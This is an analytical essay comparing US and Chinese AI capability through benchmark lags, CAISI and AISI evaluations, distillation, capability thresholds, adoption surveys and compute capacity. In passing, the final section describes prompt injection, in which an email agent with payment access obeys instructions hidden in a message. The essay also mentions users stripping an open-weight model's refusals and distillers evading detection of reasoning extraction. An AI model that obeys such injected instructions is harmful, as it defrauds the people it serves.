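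Better algorithms would also weaken the cap every year. MIRI's draft restricts research into more efficient training for this reason, but such research needs little equipment and would be much harder to police than a data centre. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations five years from now would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today, which is more than ten times the compute used to train GPT-4. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft would leave outside declared facilities, could perform that number of operations in three days.

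## Controlled tests of each country's best models

A chip count doesn't show what a country's AI models can do, so governments and researchers also test the models. In spring 2026, testers at an American government agency put the best Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. A few weeks earlier, researchers at Stanford University had put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent. The two groups measured different things and expressed the results in different units.

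### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The government testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, a new model from DeepSeek. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The work went roughly as follows:

1. CAISI committed itself in advance to a set of benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks), so it could not pick the ones that suited a conclusion. It used nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
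2. Staff ran V4 on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To check for mistakes, they repeated one of the company's published tests and reproduced its result.
3. They gave every model the same supporting software and the same allowance of text to process.
4. They fitted one statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones.
5. They looked for the American model that performed most like V4. It was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

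Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. AI companies train their models on internet text, which includes questions and answers from public benchmarks, so a model may score well because it has already seen the answers. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not released the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used largely private, although a few outside parties may have seen them.

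| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 | 6 |
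| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, led by an average of 35 points on the top three benchmarks and 4 points on the other six. The largest gap is the least certain, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest.

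To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to compare students and exam questions on one scale. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ, its chance of success is 50 per cent. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

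CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds of success by three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so

odds ratio = 3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12.5 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 58 per cent of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true odds ratio probably lies between 10 and 16.

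The formula describes each model with a single number, so a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, which is reasonable for a general comparison, but a country worried about its power grid would care much more about hacking than about school mathematics.

V4 did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, where it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released only about two months earlier. But DeepSeek itself estimated a larger gap. Its technical paper, quoted in Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), puts V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier.

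CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so its preference for benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report could look like a way to find a larger gap. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to that suspicion. PortBench's secrecy is harder to defend to a foreign government because outsiders can't check the tasks, but publishing them would let companies train on them.

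### What Stanford's 2.7 per cent measures

Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent comes from its annual AI Index report. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led the world in March with an Arena score of 1,503, while a ByteDance model had 1,464. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the 2.7 per cent to this 39-point difference, which is 2.7 per cent of the ByteDance model's score.

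Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the differences are meaningful. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that a visitor will prefer the higher-rated model. The American model's lead of 39 points therefore gives odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so visitors should prefer it about 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the two models were equal.

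The 2.7 per cent has no such meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would rise to 8.4 per cent. The Celsius scale has the same problem, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Stanford's method would give the United States an equally meaningless lead of 58 per cent on CAISI's scores (460 divided by 800).

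The Next Web also compares the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in May 2023, but the two figures are in different units. Rogelberg gives a better comparison using Arena scores from May 2023, when the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. That gap implies that visitors preferred the American model at least 85 per cent of the time. A fall from 85 to 56 per cent is large, so Stanford was right that Chinese models had become much more competitive among ordinary users.

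CAISI and Stanford both included Claude Opus 4.6 in their comparisons. In CAISI's tests it scored 999, which gives it three times V4's odds of solving a task. On Arena its odds of winning a vote against ByteDance's model were 1.25 to 1. The two comparisons used different Chinese models and different tasks. Most good models can answer an everyday question well, so an Arena visitor's choice may depend on tone or layout. A small gap in votes can therefore exist alongside a large gap in the ability to break into a computer.

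The percentage has remained popular anyway. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". That figure may be Stanford's, rounded up.

### Estimates of the lag in months

American officials also measure the lead in months. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Several groups have tried to measure the lead.

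The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag in hacking behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need ten years of experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks it was almost seven months behind, though AISI considers that evidence weaker. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

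AISI found V4 about five months behind on the 70 hacking tasks, while CAISI had found it eight months behind across its five fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar difference within one set of tests. GLM-5.2 was about as good as a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one at hacking. A statement such as "China is six months behind" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the capability being compared.

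Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks, but it covers a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also estimated the lag of open-weight models from any country at three months in an earlier analysis and four months since January 2026. These averages cover different periods and groups of models, so the smaller numbers do not show that China has been catching up.

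The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured how far Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, was behind the US frontier. K3 was less than two months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short programming problems. It was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a score the analyst calculated from early results.

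| Estimate | Models | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, quoting DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4, general | 3–6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, general | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general | 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI index | 4.4–5.3 |

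Apart from the estimate based on the Artificial Analysis index, the figures fall between three and eight months. That is good agreement for groups that used different tests, but the figures are less useful for telling whether the lag has changed by a month or two, because the choice of test makes a bigger difference than that.

### Why a month is an unstable unit

A month of lag represents more capability when the frontier is moving quickly. CAISI gave V4 a score of 800, and V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, so American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gained another 261 points in the little more than two months between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. This rough measure uses only three models from two companies, but it suggests a gain of about 33 points a month in the autumn and winter and more than 100 a month in the spring.

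The capability gap that a given lag represents also varies over longer periods. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, have improved by 14 points a year on its index since the first ones appeared in September 2024. Other models have improved by only 6 points a year. At these rates, a seven-month lag represents about 8 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. A treaty or national strategy that allowed a six-month lag would therefore allow very different capability gaps in different years.

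scaling01 also distinguishes between backward and forward lags. The backward lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability, and the forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. They are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady pace. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The announcement did not change Kimi K3's backward lag, because K3 was still about as good as American models from the previous winter. But scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would need until about March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, a forward lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14.

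Nearly all published figures are backward lags, because testers can measure them from existing models, whereas a forward lag has to be forecast. But for a government that fears a particular capability, the forward lag is what matters, because it is the time left before a rival has that capability.

The figures also depend on when companies release their models. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. ChinaTalk notes that Epoch AI dates models by public release, and argues that American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do. It therefore adds two months to the American lead. If the US government required companies to test models for an extra six months before release, the measured lag would shrink even if no Chinese laboratory made any progress.

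Rankings that include only public models can change substantially within weeks. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July. By September the same model was ninth, after American companies had released several new ones.

Each company's lag also swings over its release cycle. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each is six months behind at release. Just before the next release, the company will be 12 months behind, and its average lag will be nine months. If it takes a year between releases, the average rises to 12 months, even if each new model is still six months behind at release. CAISI and AISI usually test models soon after release, when the lag is smallest. Because several Chinese companies release models at different times, the national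 lag swings less than any one company's.

### When tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Fogelson and colleagues showed that gaps between models must eventually close on scores that have a maximum, and they have nearly closed on CAISI's mathematics tests. In July, CAISI reported scores for GLM-5.2, V4 and three leading American models on three mathematics benchmarks, and all 15 scores were between 95 and 100 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on one benchmark and Mythos Preview scored 95.0, although Mythos Preview was far ahead in hacking and software engineering.

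CAISI's formula shows why such results provide so little information about a model's ability. The information from one task is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. A task that the model solves half the time gives 0.25 units, while one that it solves 97 per cent of the time gives 0.029, so testers would need almost nine of the easier tasks to learn as much. The mathematics benchmarks are also short. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

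An official who relied on saturated tests would have concluded long ago that the best Chinese and American models were equal. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) compared GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model it had tested. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 per cent and K2 Thinking 89.3, but on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and K2 Thinking 40.0.

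Testers can replace easy benchmarks with harder ones, but this makes results from different dates harder to compare. Between April and July 2026, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. The lag CAISI estimated fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, and the new mix of tasks could explain part of that drop. Item response theory reduces this problem by using the older benchmarks still in use to link the models on a common scale, but it cannot remove the problem.

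Small choices in the test set-up also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. AISI says its results probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The lag doesn't account for price either. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that V4 cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker needs only one success, so a cheaper model that can try 45 times may do more damage than a better model that can try once for the same money. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model has some chance of success on each one, and repeated attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason.

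### Distillation and the reports of a widening gap

Chinese companies have kept the lag short partly through distillation. Developers have a stronger model answer questions, write code or solve problems step by step, then train a smaller model to reproduce the useful answers. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was appealing because developers could reuse the result of one expensive query.

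According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress calculated that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, the Institute estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk calls the evidence useful but scarce.

Others give distillation less credit. ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* reports that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's design, and that Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. Beijing called the accusations unfounded and replied that many AI companies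 use the technique. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Korea Times, describes the claims as "still contested allegations".

In autumn 2026, American companies made distillation harder. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide the reasoning that their models produce before answering, since it is valuable training material, and they use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. ChinaTalk says a program that edits files and runs tests for a customer has to show its actions, so Chinese companies can still learn from the code it writes.

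The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai did not release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November as planned, partly because of the new safeguards. It also reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use. Since 19 November, American rules have also required a licence for advanced computing that Chinese companies rent abroad above a threshold of roughly 750 H100s. Moonshot depends on rented chips and expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access entirely.

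Ahmed's figure of up to nine months is a projection from pressures like these, and nobody has yet measured a wider gap. By the Institute for Progress' estimate, a nine-month lag would mean that Chinese laboratories had lost 2.5 of the 6.5 months they gain from distillation. That seems plausible, but slower releases alone could have a similar effect. A company that went from releasing a model every six months to every 12 would add three months to its average lag, even if it kept its access to American models. That week, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times its size.

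### Thresholds defined by what a model enables

American developers use another kind of measure in their safety policies, thresholds defined by what a model would allow somebody to do. The policies require stronger precautions when a model crosses one. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of several fields. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | What the model enables, in outline |
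|---|---|
| OpenAI High (hacking) | Attackers can operate on a larger scale, for example because the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI Critical (hacking) | The model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks without human help |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training get significant help in making known weapons |
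| Anthropic CB-2 | Expert teams get significant help in making new weapons, with the potential for far greater harm than past catastrophes |

These levels are absolute. Whether a model helps a science graduate make a known weapon does not depend on what the best foreign model can do or how quickly the frontier moved this year. A threshold of this kind also cannot saturate, because once a model crosses it, the danger exists and a higher score does not change the answer.

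Connecting the definition to a test is difficult. Among government evaluations, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to doing so. Its benchmark, ExploitBench, divides an attack into stages, from crashing the browser's software to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32 per cent overall but did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable American models reached it on an average of 20. For someone defending a network, knowing which stage K3 did not reach is more useful than knowing that it is five months behind.

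The institutes also wrote that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network and succeed at least some of the time without further help, once someone gives it access and tells it to attack. It completed one of ten such attacks in a simulation. That capability falls well short of OpenAI's High level if "reasonably well-defended" means that people are monitoring the network, since no one was doing so in the simulation.

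OpenAI's hacking thresholds depend on the target's security as well as the model's ability, because they refer to "well-defended" targets. A model that meets the definition this year might not meet it after hospitals and banks improve their security. Anthropic's weapons thresholds have less of this problem because the chemistry of a known weapon does not change, though deciding what counts as "significant help" still requires a lot of judgement.

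The companies also decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold, and Chinese developers publish little that others could use to apply the same definitions to Chinese models. Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking or safeguards, and scaling01 found no hacking, biology or chemistry tests among the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test cannot show whether GLM-5.2 reaches CB-1.

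A developer uses its threshold to decide when to be careful. To turn that threshold into a standard for a country, officials would have to ask whether the country could withstand an attacker with a model at that level. They could then use the lag as a deadline. AISI describes it as preparation time, the period in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, it cannot withdraw it, users can remove its refusals, and criminals and small states get the capability along with China.

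If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI measured, a hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers would have to start at least five months before an American company released the dangerous model that made the work urgent.

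## Surveys and usage records of deployment

CAISI could measure how well DeepSeek V4 repairs software, but its scores do not cover how many companies, hospitals or army units use such a model. Some scholars think how widely a country uses AI matters more than the quality of its best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known version of this argument in *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024). He distinguishes a country's ability to produce breakthroughs (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread them through the economy (diffusion capacity).

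Ding thinks diffusion matters especially for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such technologies keep improving and find uses in many industries, but their full benefits depend on other inventions. Electricity raised productivity as engineers improved power generation, manufacturers reorganised their factories and inventors designed household appliances. The country that makes the first breakthrough may therefore gain less than the country that uses the technology most widely. Ding's main example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He credits its rise to manufacturers who used machine tools across almost every branch of industry, and gives less weight to the newer electrical and chemical industries.

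In testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) applied this idea to China. He divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on science and technology, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank on innovation indicators, such as research spending by the top three firms, was 13.8, close to the US average of 11.9. On diffusion indicators, such as links between businesses and universities, China averaged 47.2 and the US 26.9. He concluded that most assessments overrated China, as earlier ones had overrated the Soviet Union.

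Much of this evidence is old. Ding's cloud computing figures date from 2018. He also told the senators that Chinese language models trailed by years, but testers now measure the lag in months. The Chinese government has since made diffusion its priority. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the American strategy of relying on the best models and the Chinese strategy of relying on adoption as different theories of how to win.

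The main reply to Ding is that some AI capabilities give an advantage without spreading widely. An attacker who gets a model that finds unknown software flaws can use it that week, with a small team and without reorganising factories. JPMorganChase warns that models like Claude Mythos could widen differences in capability "overnight". Similarly, if a model speeds up the design of its successor, only the staff of one company need to use it at first, and according to the dominance doctrine their lead would then grow.

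Ding partly concedes this. He told the senators that his argument is mainly about economic growth, and that a focus on innovation may be right for military power. But cyber defence depends on diffusion, because every hospital and water company has to repair its own systems. A frontier model can therefore help attackers immediately, but defenders only as fast as they install the repairs.

### What American surveys count

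The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. It draws on a sample of 1.2 million firms and contacts 200,000 at a time, so each firm gets the questions every 12 weeks. About 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025.

Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". By that autumn, about 10 per cent of firms said yes. The bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17 per cent almost immediately and to 18 per cent by the end of the year. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses that the old question missed, such as marketing and administration. European data support this. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, 35 per cent use it for marketing and sales and 21 per cent for production.

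By early October 2026 the share had reached 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultancy's regularly updated copy of the census figures. The Census Bureau then had to adopt President Trump's new term for AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

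Other American measures give very different answers.

| Measure | Date | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any function in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | 18 |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | November 2025 | 41 |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product or service | September 2026 | Over 50 |
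| Workers whose employer uses AI (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | November 2025 | 78 |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of these surveys and attributes most of the difference between them to who is in the sample. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. If 40 per cent of those large firms and 18 per cent of the rest used AI, about 18 per cent of all firms would use it, but they would employ about 30 per cent of workers.

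But weighting cannot explain the whole gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the bureau's employment-weighted figure at 32 per cent, still far below 78. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as how the questions were worded and who answered them. Allen suggests that census respondents may report only substantial use, while senior executives may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

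The payments figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Payment records are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but they omit free tools and do not show whether anyone used what the company bought.

A yes-or-no question also does not show how little some firms use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI, but that executives spend an average of only 1.5 hours a week on it. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of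 the bank's training programme for small businesses, in which only 18 per cent of AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### Comparing countries

Official surveys are a poor basis for ranking countries by AI use. European statisticians ask firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies. St. Louis Fed economists used the European pattern to predict that 34 per cent of American firms would report using AI for any purpose, twice the share the Census Bureau found after changing its question. Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms have suggested the reverse.

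Technology companies can compare AI use across countries with their own records. Microsoft uses data from devices that run its software to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI. Anthropic compares each country's share of conversations with its Claude models with that country's share of the world's working-age population. Both methods avoid differences in the wording of survey questions, but each company's data mainly cover its own customers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its records cannot show how much people there use AI.

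The Cipher Brief reports that Stanford's AI Index ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, behind Singapore at 61 per cent and the United Arab Emirates at 54 per cent. Singapore's higher rate probably does not mean it is better protected than the United States, because a small, rich country with good internet access can reach a high rate using models that foreigners built and could withdraw.

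Counting tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, gives a different picture. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) cites a projection that China, with about 17 per cent of the world's population, would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. A token from a small, cheap model counts the same as one from a frontier model, so token counts are a better measure of activity than of what people achieved.

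### China's AI Plus targets

Under its AI Plus initiative, the Chinese government has set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for "intelligent terminals" and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030, according to BCG. Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers and cars.

The percentages are hard to interpret without a rule for calculating them. Penetration could mean the share of people who own such a device, the share of new devices that include AI, or the share of companies that use an agent. If the government counted devices, China could get most of the way to 70 per cent as people replaced their old phones, even if they never used the AI features. If it counted companies that use agents in their daily work, the target would be much harder to reach. Neither measure could be compared with a count of American firms.

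The targets are absolute, since China could meet them whatever Americans do. They also cover the whole economy, so a phone that edits photographs and a system that detects faults in the power grid could each count toward the total, although only the grid system helps to protect the country.

### Military use

Public information about military AI consists mostly of strategies, contracts and officials' statements. These show what an armed force has bought or promised, but provide much less information about how its units use AI.

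In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy, which stated that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that matching budgets did not follow. Intelligence and planning staff already use AI, largely through platforms from companies such as Palantir, according to Carlos Perez of TrustedSec. AI is used less on the battlefield, partly because most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or sensors. In March the Army announced Project ARIA to develop AI that works with poor communications, but the project is still at an early stage.

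Most public evidence about China's armed forces comes from American agencies and think tanks, which have limited access and reasons to take the threat seriously. According to The Cipher Brief, China is quickly deploying autonomous drones and adding drone swarms to its military doctrine. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that the Chinese military is using DeepSeek to help modernise its healthcare. None of this shows how many units use AI or how well it works for them.

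The Cipher Brief claims that armed forces need years to absorb AI, which would make a lead of a few months nearly meaningless. It gives no measurements, but there are plausible reasons for the claim. Aaron Estes, the former defence and intelligence official, says that most programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that people trust. Programmes need clean data, secure places to run, clear legal authority and connections to older equipment. Ding notes that with earlier technologies, too, a military could be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches.

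As an example with invented numbers of what follows if the claim is right, suppose country A's best model is seven months ahead of country B's, but A's armed forces take 36 months to put a new model into general use and B's take 24. B then has an equally good model in use after 31 months (7 + 24), five months before A, because its 12-month advantage in adoption more than offsets A's seven-month lead.

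The claim is more convincing for tanks and ships than for hacking. A cyber unit or a team of intelligence analysts can start using a new model once it has permission and a secure connection. War can also speed up adoption, and Perez says Ukraine has shown this with autonomous drones. A government can also lose access to a model it already uses. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but it refused to waive its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

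### How many AI workers a country could run

Surveys record how much AI people use now. In an emergency a government would also need to know how much it could use, which depends on its chips. The calculation is

AI workers = chips available × output per chip ÷ output needed per task.

If output is measured in tokens per day and the task is one day's work, the answer is the number of AI workers the chips could keep busy.

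The number of chips is the best-documented input. By Epoch AI's median estimates, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China, according to an analysis cited by BCG, which would be about 15.2 million H100-equivalents. If each country uses half of its chips to run models, as OpenAI did in 2025, China would have about 0.95 million H100-equivalents for that purpose and the United States 7.6 million.

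The other two inputs have no agreed values. A chip produces far more tokens a second with a small model than with a large one, and a day's work might take one million tokens or 20 million, depending on the job and on how much the model reasons before answering. So the table uses three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Tokens per chip per second | Tokens per worker per day | Workers in China | Workers in the United States |
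|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 20 million | 1.2 million | 9.8 million |
| Middle | 1,000 | 5 million | 16 million | 131 million |
| High | 3,000 | 1 million | 246 million | 2.0 billion |

In the middle case, a chip produces 86.4 million tokens a day (1,000 × 86,400 seconds), enough for about 17 workers. The high result is 200 times the low one, whereas the top of ChinaTalk's range for China's compute is less than three times the bottom, so more precise chip counts would do little to narrow the range of results.

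The ratio between the countries is steadier, because it stays at eight to one as long as both get the same output from each chip and need the same output for each task. But Chinese companies have worked hard to make their models cheap to run. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6, then the top Chinese model, cost $1.71 per million tokens, and GPT-5.5 cost $11.25, according to BCG. If that difference came entirely from computing costs, China would get 6.6 times as many tokens from each chip, and the American lead in tokens would shrink to about 1.2 to one. That would help explain how China could process half of the world's tokens with far fewer chips. But prices also include profit, and the company with the best model can charge more, so the true ratio is probably between 1.2 and eight.

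A model wastes the tokens it spends on failed attempts. On PortBench, the CAISI test of rewriting programs, GPT-5.5 succeeded 78 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 44 per cent. If each model tried again until it succeeded, and each attempt used the same number of tokens, V4 would need about 1.8 times as many tokens per finished task. This would raise the American lead in completed work to between 2.2 to one and 14 to one. The term "AI worker" also overstates the ability of a program that may fail at any job longer than a few hours.

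### What matters for security

Running capacity is the most useful of these measures for a security-only standard, because a government can compare it with a specific defensive job. Suppose a country has 20,000 essential organisations, such as hospitals, banks and water companies, and wants ten AI workers watching each one's networks around the clock. On the middle assumptions, running those 200,000 AI workers takes about 11,600 H100-equivalents, roughly twice the number of chips in Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol. On the low assumptions it takes about 154,000, which many countries do not have.

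Adoption surveys help much less. Among American firms that use AI, the most common uses are sales and marketing (52 per cent) and strategy and business development (45 per cent). Information technology (41 per cent) is closer to defence, but it includes help desks as well as searches for software flaws. Figures for essential services would be more relevant. About a quarter of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in October 2026, and Kent Applied notes that nursing homes and similar facilities were about half as likely to use it as clinics and other outpatient services. But these figures do not show whether the businesses used AI for security or for other work.

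Wide deployment can also give attackers more targets. If a company's AI agent reads email and can make payments, an attacker can hide instructions in a message, and the agent may obey them. Managers may not know which tools their staff use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found workers using AI in 23 per cent of firms, although only 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 per cent of small-business owners who used AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it.

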